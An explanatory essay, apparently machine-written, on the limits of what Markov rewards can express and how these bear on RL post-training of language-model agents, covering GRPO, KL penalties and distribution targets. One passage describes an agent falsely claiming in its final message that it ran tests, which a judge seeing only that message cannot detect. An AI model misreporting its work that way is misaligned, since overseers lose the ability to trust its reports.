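# Whether the Expressive Limits of Markov Reward Matter for Aligning Language-Model Agents

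## What a Markov reward can and cannot express

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, and a formula, a test or a judge turns what it did into a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward on average. Researchers developed the method on board games, video games and robots. AI companies now use it in the later stages of training large language models, including those that work as agents, writing code and using tools over many steps.

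Designers who train an agent with a Markov reward can fail to get what they want for two reasons. They may choose the wrong rewards, so that some bad behaviour earns a high reward. Or they may want to rank behaviour in a way that no Markov reward can express. Several theorems, most of them published since 2021, prove that such goals exist. Whether these goals matter for language-model agents depends on the theorems' assumptions, most of which are in the basic definitions.

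### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The process is called "Markov" because the current state holds everything about the past that is relevant to what comes next. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking actions. For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model's probabilities over next tokens. A trajectory is one complete run of the process.

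A Markov reward r(s,a) depends only on the current state and action, or in some versions on the latest transition from one state to the next. Adding the rewards along a trajectory gives its return:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Policies and environments can both involve chance, so the standard measure of a policy is its expected return J(π), the average of G over the trajectories it produces. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher J.

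The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Michael Littman later restated this claim, which is known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, and if every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

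### Two senses of expressing a task

Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of when a reward expresses a task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives two. Under the weaker definition, a task is a desired policy, and a reward expresses it if that policy is optimal under the reward. Such a reward nearly always exists. For any policy that picks a single action in each state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other makes the policy optimal. But this construction is nearly useless, because a designer who can write it down already knows the right action in every state.

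The stronger answer treats a task as a policy ordering, a ranking of all policies from worse to better, and requires the reward to reproduce the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate prefer this version because training seldom finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to correctly rank the flawed policies that training does find. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) adopt the same standard for the same reason in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of writing down an objective.

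In a small grid world from a widely used textbook, one cell is the goal and another is a fire. The instruction "reach the goal as fast as possible" determines the optimal policy, but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever. Most designers would want the reward to rank those two behaviors, which the weaker standard does not require.

Still, the ordering standard is strict. A reward that swaps two dreadful policies at the bottom of the ranking fails it, even though the mistake doesn't matter. So a proof that no Markov reward can express some ordering is weaker evidence of trouble than a proof that none can rank the right behaviour first. The best-known example in the literature is of the second, more worrying kind.

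### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. They let Alice describe her task in any of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, with everything outside the set unacceptable;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
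- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

For each of the three forms of description, they prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. One simple case is enough to prove this for all three.

Suppose an agent comes to decision point A and then to decision point B, and at each it can take action 1 or action 2. The task is to act the same way at both, and either action will do. A coding agent told to indent two files consistently, with tabs or with spaces, has a task of this shape. Assume that the agent reaches B whatever it did at A, and that the state at B holds no record of the earlier choice. Fold any discounting into the rewards at B. There are four deterministic policies:

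| Choice at A | Choice at B | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | r(A,1) + r(B,1) | yes |
| 2 | 2 | r(A,2) + r(B,2) | yes |
| 1 | 2 | r(A,1) + r(B,2) | no |
| 2 | 1 | r(A,2) + r(B,1) | no |

Now suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Their returns must then both equal the maximum, M:

r(A,1) + r(B,1) = r(A,2) + r(B,2) = M.

The returns of the two unacceptable policies also add up to 2M, because their sum contains the same four numbers as the sum for the acceptable policies. Neither return can exceed M, the maximum, so both must equal M. The unacceptable policies are therefore optimal too, and the reward does not distinguish consistent behaviour from inconsistent behaviour.

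Lowering the bar does not rescue the task. Alice might drop the demand for a tie and ask only that each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable one. Then the acceptable pair would need a larger total than the unacceptable pair, and the totals are equal. (The lower bar does rescue other tasks. "Anything but action 2 both times" becomes expressible once the reward for action 2 is merely smaller.)

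Abel and colleagues give the proof for the opposite task, in which the agent must choose differently at the two points. Relabelling the actions at one point turns either task into the other. They show that changing the discount factor or the environment's dynamics does not help. Their gridworld version is "always move in the same direction". In a summary post under the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) use a robot that should circle an obstacle, clockwise or anticlockwise, without turning back. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which its position on the grid does not indicate.

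The counterexample disappears if the state at B records the choice at A. B then splits into two states, and the reward can be 1 for repeating the earlier action and 0 otherwise, so both consistent policies earn 1 and both mixed ones earn 0. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that history-based rewards would remove their counterexamples. They reply that they take the environment's states as given, and ask whether letting the reward depend on history would mean changing the state space too. That is a fair way to limit a theorem, but it means the result is about a mismatch between a task and a particular description of the world. A designer who controls the description can often remove the mismatch.

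In a finite environment, an efficient test can determine whether a Markov reward can express a given task. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounted for delay. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear-programming solver either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They conclude that the problem is not limited to contrived cases. But a random set of policies does not much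 resemble anything a person would want, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a Markov reward cannot express a real goal.

The same paper also shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. This result has had less attention and may matter more in practice, because Alice may need to know which environment Bob will face before she can write his reward.

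The main theorem is that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an essay that treats reward as a language for stating preferences, informally restates the theorem as holding for any finite environment. That stronger claim is false, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others captures any set of acceptable policies.

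### The axioms behind a reward

Counterexamples show that a Markov reward cannot express every goal, but they don't provide a general way to tell which goals it cannot express. Bowling and colleagues answer this general question by assuming that a designer has preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite record of observations and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to histories. They then ask what conditions these preferences must meet for a reward to reproduce them.

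Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence means that if A is better than B, a gamble between A and some third possibility C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted flip that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, because the chocolate is common to both.

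Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function u assigns each history a number such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that completeness excludes anyone who holds that happiness and justice, for example, have no common measure. Continuity excludes absolute priorities, such as refusing even the smallest loss of safety for any gain in convenience. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older result that representing preferences without continuity requires a list of numbers compared in order of importance, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter.

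Independence is the most restrictive axiom, though it looks the most harmless. Bowling and colleagues give an example with four possible runs, each with a usefulness score and a second score. Run LL scores (1, −1), LR scores (0, −1), RL scores (1, −1) and RR scores (0, 1). The goal is to maximize average usefulness while keeping the average second score at zero or above.

Option X is an even chance of RL or RR, with an average usefulness of 0.5 and an average second score of 0, which meets the constraint. Option Y is LL for certain, with a usefulness of 1 and a second score of −1, which breaks the constraint, so X is better. Replacing the outcome of each option with RR half the time lowers X's usefulness to 0.25 and raises its second score to 0.5, while Y's usefulness falls to 0.5 and its second score rises to 0. Both options now meet the constraint and Y is more useful, so the preference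 has flipped even though both options were changed in the same way.

This goal is reasonable. Anyone who works to a budget or a quota has similar preferences, because the value of one more risky run depends on how many there are already. Many people also violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, where they reverse their choice between two gambles when a component common to both changes. A designer might accept independence as a rule of rational choice for single decisions but not want to impose it on the long-run averages of a system that runs millions of times.

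The four conditions do not yet give a Markov reward. They give a utility for whole histories, and one can turn that into a reward by paying out, at each step, the change in utility that the step brings about. Such a payment generally depends on everything that came before. For a Markov reward Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two alternative futures: the preference between the futures may grow weaker, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step, but it may not change direction. With all five conditions in place, and only then, utility takes the form

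u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where h is whatever follows. This is a discounted sum of Markov rewards, with a discount that can vary from step to step. The condition extends an earlier proposal by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, whose additivity axiom covers the case without discounting.

The same-action task fails here. Let d be the amount by which action 1 is better than action 2 at B, when B is considered alone. The difference must be γ₁·d after action 1 at A and γ₂·d after action 2 at A, where neither γ₁ nor γ₂ is negative. The task needs γ₁·d to be positive and γ₂·d to be negative, which no value of d allows. The task violates none of the four older conditions.

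The theorem assumes that designers prefer one policy to another only because of the histories the two produce. A counterexample in Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper violates this assumption because its two policies differ only in a state the agent never enters. No reward can rank one above the other, and Bowling and colleagues do not count a preference between them as a preference about outcomes. Abel and Ho call the assumption a natural choice but only one of several.

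### Three separate limits

The limits of Markov reward have three causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

One limit of a Markov reward is that it depends only on the present step, so it cannot favour an action because of what the agent did earlier unless the state records it. This is the only limit that the same-action task runs into. Adding memory to the state or scoring the whole trajectory at the end removes it. Subramani and colleagues include arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers among their 17 formalisms, though they regard them as generally intractable to optimise, and Abel and colleagues worry that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length. Both objections are about the difficulty of learning, so the goal can still be expressed.

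Linearity is a different matter. Write P(ξ) for the probability that a policy produces trajectory ξ. Its expected return is

J(π) = Σ P(ξ)·G(ξ),

a sum in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability, whatever the probabilities of the rest. Replace G with any other score, including one that takes in the entire trajectory, and the sum keeps this form. It follows that an agent which flips a coin between two policies at the start can never score higher than the better of the two. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the uniquely optimal policy. More memory does not help, because the goal is about how often things happen across many runs, and no single run contains that information. The constrained goal with the four runs is out of reach for the same reason. To express it, the objective itself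 has to depend on the outcome distribution, meaning how often each trajectory or result occurs under the policy.

The remaining limit concerns instructions about what must stay possible. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. If a robot walks the same route through two buildings, and the doors lock behind it in only one of them, the two trajectories can be identical at every step. A score computed from the trajectory alone must then be the same for both, even though the robot obeyed the instruction in only one building. Philosophers call facts about what could or could not happen modal. A reward that depends on modal facts needs information about the environment's dynamics. Designers can supply that information by hand for a single environment they know well, but they cannot build it into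 one ordinary reward for all environments.

Skalse and Abate define three classes of tasks: multi-objective tasks, which combine several rewards into one objective; risk-sensitive tasks, where a certain reward of 5 might rank above an even chance of 11 or nothing; and modal tasks. They prove that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in each class. A Markov reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task combines its rewards in a fixed weighted sum.

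These classes are based on subject matter and do not correspond one to one with the causes. Modal tasks match the limit on possibility. Judging a policy by the worst of several average rewards violates linearity, while strict priority among rewards violates continuity. Risk-sensitive tasks fail for different reasons. If the designer values large totals at less than face value, the obstacle is that a Markov reward cannot depend on history, since a score for the whole trajectory can reduce the total accordingly once the run is over. If the designer cares about the average of the worst few per cent of runs, no score for a single trajectory is enough.

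## How language-model training scores whole responses and task runs

A Markov reward fails to express the same-action task only when the state at the second decision holds no record of the first. This is seldom true for language models, because their input at each step is normally the whole text so far. Their training also usually gives one score to a complete response or task run.

### From comparisons to a score

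Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. All later training is called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three kinds of optimisation. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference fine-tuning uses people's choices between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses programs that check answers. Early post-training used little data by current standards. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

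To turn comparisons into scores, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number r(x,y). The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It assumes that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))).

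Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

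Many earlier reward models took a single transition as input. Subramani and colleagues point out that this assumes a Markov reward can express the task. A reward model for language takes the whole response, so it can penalise a contradiction between the first and last paragraphs. But annotators compare two responses, not two policies, so their choice cannot convey that they want the model to vary its answers.

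For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares the answer with a known result or runs tests on it. They may also use a judge, a language model that grades the response against written criteria. Coding agents can have several of these at once. Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, an openly available model, to solve software problems over many turns of tool calls and edits. The main part of its score was for completing the task, and a judge added points for criteria such as including a markdown table in the final message. The total is a weighted sum,

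R(τ) = λ₁R₁(τ) + λ₂R₂(τ) + …,

where τ is the trajectory. The agent receives nothing until the run ends. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used a version of the paper's training method for its Composer 2.5 model.

### From a score to an update

For each prompt, the training system samples a group of attempts. Frans and colleagues used 32 groups of 32 runs per training step. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts each run's score into an advantage, which measures how much better the run did than the rest of its group. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, write it as

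Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 8 of 32 runs pass a test worth 1 point, the mean is 0.25, and each passing run gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing run about −0.6.

The policy-gradient update then makes the tokens of a run more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In symbols, the update follows the average of

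Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is the context before token aₜ, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that token more likely. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it less noisy. Practical algorithms also limit how far one update can move the policy, and many add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

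When every run in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Frans and colleagues had this problem with some of their criteria. The starting model never included a markdown table, so GRPO had no successful example to reinforce, and after 200 training steps the rate was still zero. The rate rose to 85% when they added written hints to the failed turns and trained the model to imitate how it behaved when it could see the hint. Training had failed even though the score expressed the goal correctly, so anyone looking for the effects of expressive limits in trained models has to rule out this kind of failure.

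A single score at the end of a long run also gives little information about which steps mattered. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied a search agent trained with a critic, a network that predicts the final score from each point in the run. In the median run, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions. They therefore assign credit to whole turns first and then adjust it token by token. Chakrabarti and Indurthi instead compare actions from different runs in matching situations. Neither method changes the reward. Ren and colleagues' objective is still J = E[R(τ)], the average score of a run, and it is the same whether each token or each complete turn is treated as an action.

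### Why the history limit disappears

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far. In an agent's run, tool results also become part of the context.

Each context records all the tokens and tool results that led to it, so only one route leads to any given context. Contexts therefore form a tree in which the prompt is the root, each possible next token or tool result starts a new branch, and finished runs are the leaves. A robot on a grid, by contrast, can reach the same square by many routes.

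Any rule f that assigns a number to each finished run can be expressed as a Markov reward. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is f(ξ) for run ξ. This reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state and action, which together contain the entire run. Without discounting, its return is exactly f(ξ). Conversely, the sum of any step-by-step rewards along a run depends only on the run, so it is a trajectory score. Markov rewards and trajectory scores therefore express the same goals in a tree of contexts.

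The number of possible histories, which worried Abel and colleagues, is less of an obstacle in language-model training. The same long context will almost never occur twice, but a pretrained network can generalise across similar texts. It would have to do this whatever the reward was.

He and colleagues prove a related result about learning. Suppose every token has an unknown true reward, and the score of the whole response is the discounted sum of these rewards. Training on the response's score alone still gives the correct update on average. Scoring only at the end can make learning slower and noisier, but it does not change the goal.

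The same-action task is now easy if both decisions fall in one conversation. When a coding agent indents its second file, its context includes its edit to the first file, and a test on the finished run can reward using the same indentation in both files.

If the two files are edited in separate conversations, each with its own score, the scores again cannot express the task. The total is then one number for the first choice plus one for the second, and that sum cannot separate matching choices from mixed ones. A longer context window doesn't help, because the first edit was never in the second conversation.

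A designer could score the two conversations as a pair and reward matching choices, even though neither context contains the other choice. If the agent independently uses tabs with probability p in each conversation, its expected paired score is p² + (1−p)², which is highest when p is 0 or 1, so training would push the agent towards a fixed convention. The designer's choice of what counts as one run can therefore determine whether a goal is expressible.

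### Trajectory scores among 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues place one formalism above another if it can express every policy ordering that the other can, in every finite environment. They settle all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms. Five of the formalisms are enough to locate language-model training:

| Formalism | Value of a policy | What the value can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] | one transition at a time |
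| Reward machines | the same sum, with R chosen by a finite memory | one transition and a few facts about the past |
| Functions from trajectories to real numbers | E[f(ξ)] | anything in a single run |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | f(E[G]) | the average return over many runs |
| Functions from trajectory lotteries to real numbers | f(outcome distribution) | how often each run occurs |

Training on a trajectory score belongs in the third row. That row can generally express more than the two above it, but all three are equally expressive when contexts form a tree. The analysis covers only policies whose choices depend only on the current state, but this doesn't exclude any policies for a model whose current state includes its past.

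Some scorers are weaker than the third row allows. Another of the 17 formalisms, linear temporal logic, gives a run 1 if it satisfies a logical formula and 0 if it does not, so it cannot put three runs in strict order. A pass/fail verifier likewise cannot rank a clean solution above an ugly one that passes the same tests, and both above a failure, but a finer score can.

The third and fourth rows differ in whether the function f is applied before or after averaging. Suppose a coding agent gets two marks between 0 and 1, for correctness and readability, and the designer cares about the lower of the two. Policy A writes correct but unreadable code in half its runs (1, 0) and readable but wrong code in the other half (0, 1). Policy B scores (0.4, 0.4) every time. If we take the lower mark in each run and then average, A scores 0 and B scores 0.4, so B ranks higher. If we average each mark first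 and then take the lower, A scores 0.5 and B still scores 0.4, so A ranks higher.

A trajectory score can express the run-by-run version but not the version that averages the marks over runs first. For code, the run-by-run version is clearly better, since no user benefits from the average of a wrong program and an unreadable one. Skalse and Abate's theorem that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only in a fixed weighted sum applies to objectives that are already averages over runs. Within a run, a trajectory score can combine the marks in any way, so Frans and colleagues could have used something other than a weighted sum.

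### The limit that stays

Averages over runs are another matter. Whatever the score f, its expected value J = Σ P(ξ)·f(ξ) stays linear in the outcome distribution P. If an agent follows policy π₁ for a whole run with probability λ, and policy π₂ otherwise, then

J(mixture) = λJ(π₁) + (1−λ)J(π₂).

This weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two. A language model does not even need a coin to behave like the mixture. At each context h it can use the token probabilities

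w(h)·π₁(a | h) + (1−w(h))·π₂(a | h),

where w(h) is the probability that a run which has reached h came from π₁. Multiplying these probabilities along a run gives back exactly the mixture's outcome distribution. The mixture is therefore an ordinary policy that training could find, but no trajectory score can make it better than both of its parts.

If two responses tie for the top score, any mix of the two is equally good, including always giving the same one. If one response scores higher than all the others, always giving it is best. A designer can use a fixed score to encourage or discourage a response, but not to specify that it should appear in 30% of runs. Subramani and colleagues prove this limit using a related goal, that some outcome should occur with at least a given probability.

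An expressivity gap exists when no fixed trajectory score, however accurate the scorer, can rank policies correctly for a goal. Language models have a maximum length, so the number of possible runs is finite, and Subramani and colleagues can apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If a designer judges policies only by the runs they produce, and can rank all the policies consistently, then every expressivity gap violates the theorem's continuity or independence axiom. Subramani and colleagues concede that someone who accepts both axioms might wonder whether richer objectives offer much benefit. But anyone who sets a quota or a budget over many runs already rejects independence.

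GRPO complicates the linear picture by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of responses. For a pass/fail score with pass probability p, and a large group, the expected update follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. Both rise with p, so the ranking of policies on any one prompt stays the same. But prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails gain weight relative to the rest.

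The other is imitation, which does not maximise an expected score. If 60% of the example answers use tabs, the model that fits them best uses tabs 60% of the time. Imitation can therefore teach a model a frequency, provided someone has examples with the right frequency. Developers also increasingly use imitation in post-training. Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train specialist models with reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match them on outputs that the final model generates. Kimi K3, for instance, had nine specialists. But if reinforcement learning has pushed a specialist towards a single answer, the final model will learn that preference too.

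### Where agents lose part of the state

The tree argument requires the context to contain the complete history. Ren et al. and Frans et al. both assume this in their models. The assumption can fail on long tasks, because an agent that runs out of room in its context has to drop old text or replace it with a summary. If the summary records that the agent indented the first file but omits how, two different histories lead to the same context and the branches merge. The agent then can't match its earlier indentation without reopening the file.

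A scorer with the full log can still reward a match, so the task remains expressible. If the scorer instead scores each turn from the shortened context, the expressive limit of Markov reward applies in full.

An agent with memory across sessions might save the note "tabs" and load it in the next session, where its score can depend on whether its output matches the note. But if the first session's score covers only that session, the agent gets no credit for writing the note. Designers can score several sessions as one run, though the score then gives even less information about which step mattered.

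The environment may also contain facts that never appear in the context. Chakrabarti and Indurthi, who train agents in a simulated household and a simulated web shop, distinguish between the observation they use to match situations across runs, the policy's full context, and the environment's hidden state. They warn that two matching observations may come from different hidden states.

When several hidden states fit the same context, the best a policy can do is maximise its average score over them. Suppose a bug report does not specify whether a function should return an empty list or raise an error on empty input, and the hidden tests require the list in 70% of projects. Always returning the list scores 0.7 on average, while returning it 70% of the time and raising an error 30% of the time scores only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The trained agent will therefore return the list every time and be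 wrong in three projects out of ten. Asking the user or searching the project for similar functions would help, but a better scoring rule would not, because the tests are already right in every project.

Designers can also reintroduce the limit by rewarding single turns, usually to give faster feedback. If a judge grades each turn from that turn alone, the total is a sum of separate marks, and the same-action task is inexpressible even though the policy has the full history in its context. Giving the judge the history removes the problem. The credit-assignment methods also give each turn a number, but that number estimates how much the turn contributed to the final score. A poor estimate can slow or bias learning, but it does not change which runs the designers have marked as good.

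### What the scorer knows and what the policy knows

The scorer's information determines which goals the score can express, while the policy's information determines how well an agent can meet them. In Abel and colleagues' story of Alice and Bob, these can differ, since Alice may know every detail of the environment while Bob has to learn from interaction alone. In the experiments of Frans and colleagues, the judge receives information about how to solve each problem correctly, which helps it distinguish sound solutions from ones that only look sound. The agent does not have this information when it acts.

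The scorer can also have less information than the policy. Suppose a judge receives only an agent's final message, and one agent ran the tests while another falsely claims that it did. The two messages may be identical, in which case they get the same score. This is a proxy error, meaning that the reward scores some runs differently from what the designers intended. It is not an expressivity gap, because the full log would let the judge tell the two runs apart.

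## Reaching distributional goals with a KL penalty or an adaptive reward

A fixed trajectory score can make one response best or leave several tied, but it cannot make a particular mixture of responses best. The training objective can do that only if it includes a term that is not a plain average over runs. Many training recipes include such a term, the KL penalty, though developers add it for other reasons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the language model near the text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A less common choice is an adaptive reward, whose formula changes during training with the statistics of the model's outputs.

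### The policy that a KL penalty makes optimal

Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with response y. For each prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the policy π produces. It is zero when π matches the reference model π_ref, and it grows as π favours responses that π_ref seldom produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

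Lambert derives the optimal policy line by line, and a shorter version is enough here. Both terms of J are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Now define a new distribution,

p*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β·log(p*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Putting this in place of r in the formula for J leaves

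J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals p*, so p* is the only optimal policy. It reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

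The penalty on a response rises with the policy's probability of giving it. J is therefore not linear in the outcome distribution, and a mixture of two policies can score higher than either policy alone. The penalty changes the objective but leaves the trajectory score r fixed, so r still has all the limits of a fixed score.

The formula also runs backwards. Suppose a designer wants the model to follow some distribution p. Solving for the reward gives

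r(x,y) = β·log(p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any constant for each prompt. With this reward, p is the optimal policy. The only condition is that the reference model gives some probability to every response that p includes. Rafailov and colleagues prove the matching statement about rewards: under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt. Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on this result. Instead of fitting a separate reward model, it adjusts the language model until the log ratios between its own probabilities and the reference model's fit the annotators' choices.

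*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the same optimum holds for an agent's whole trajectories. An agent cannot change how often an unreliable tool fails, so it cannot produce every distribution over trajectories. But the designer can still make any policy p with the reference model's support optimal by setting the reward to the sum of β·log(p(aₜ|hₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|hₜ)) over the agent's own tokens, excluding tool results.

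### Setting a frequency through the reward

Suppose that users ask a model for a short biography of a scientist, and that the reference model writes about men 90% of the time and about women 10% of the time. Every biography of a woman scores δ points more than every biography of a man, and nothing else affects the score. At the optimum, the odds of a biography of a woman are

(10/90)·exp(δ/β).

If δ is zero, the split stays at 90/10. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) likewise point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that when two correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. A 50/50 split requires exp(δ/β) = 9, so δ must be β·ln 9, or about 2.2β.

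The table gives the optimal share of women for several advantages and two values of β. The second column shows how often annotators would have to choose a woman's biography over a man's for a Bradley–Terry reward model to learn each advantage.

| Advantage δ | Annotators choosing the woman | Share of women, β = 0.05 | Share of women, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 23% | 11% |
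| 0.11 | 52.7% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 99.96% | 23% |
| 1.1 | 75.0% | over 99.99% | 50% |

When β is small, the share is very sensitive to the score. At β = 0.05, scoring men half a point lower removes them almost completely, and an error of 0.05 points, far too small for anyone to notice in a reward model, turns an even split into 73/27. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) finds the same exponential in a general analysis of inaccurate rewards, where an error of size e enters as exp(e/β).

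The split also depends on β, which developers adjust for unrelated reasons. Suppose a team sets the advantage to give a 50/50 split, then halves β to raise scores on other tasks. The odds become 81/9, or 9 to 1, so the model now writes about women 90% of the time.

### What comparisons of single outputs leave out

The required reward contains π_ref, the reference model's frequencies. An annotator who compares one biography of a man with one biography of a woman can't see these frequencies. If the two are equally well written, an unbiased annotator will choose each half the time. The reward model then learns equal scores, and the optimal policy keeps the 90/10 split. This can happen even if the annotator cares a great deal about balance, because balance is a property of many biographies taken together.

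Annotators who knew about the problem could not easily fix it by voting for women more often. To produce an even split, they would have to choose the woman 52.7% of the time if β is 0.05, 75% if β is 0.5, and 90% if β is 1. These percentages depend on the reference model and on β, which the developers may choose months later, rather than on what the annotators think of the biographies. DPO has the same problem, since it fits the same choices and has the same optimum.

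This missing information matters only where the designer cares about frequencies. For factual questions, the designer wants the right answer every time, and a comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is enough to convey that. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, mention a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants a model to repeat in half of its answers.

A designer who does care about frequencies can measure them by sampling. After finding the 90/10 split in a thousand biographies from the reference model, the designer could add a bonus of 2.2β to the score of each biography of a woman. Annotators could also see the imbalance if they compared whole batches of biographies instead of single ones. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, studies a more direct method called distribution matching, in which designers specify a target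 distribution and train the model towards it. He shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a special case of distribution matching. Some distribution-matching methods take the desired frequencies as constraints and solve for the bonuses automatically.

Calculating the bonus by hand is harder when the score also depends on other qualities. Each group's optimal share depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's biographies of that group, and a few very high scores can dominate this average. Suppose β is 0.05, all biographies of men score 0, and half the biographies of women score +0.1 and half −0.1. The two groups have the same average score, but the optimal share of women rises from 10% to 29% because the scores of women's biographies vary more.

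GRPO complicates the calculation further because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If only the scientist's sex affects the score, δ cancels out, and a δ of 0.01 leads to the same update as a δ of 10. With a separate KL penalty at β = 0.05, any positive δ then pushes the share of women towards 100%. If other qualities also affect the score, and vary equally among men and women, the δ that gives an even split is 2.2β times the standard deviation, which changes as the model learns.

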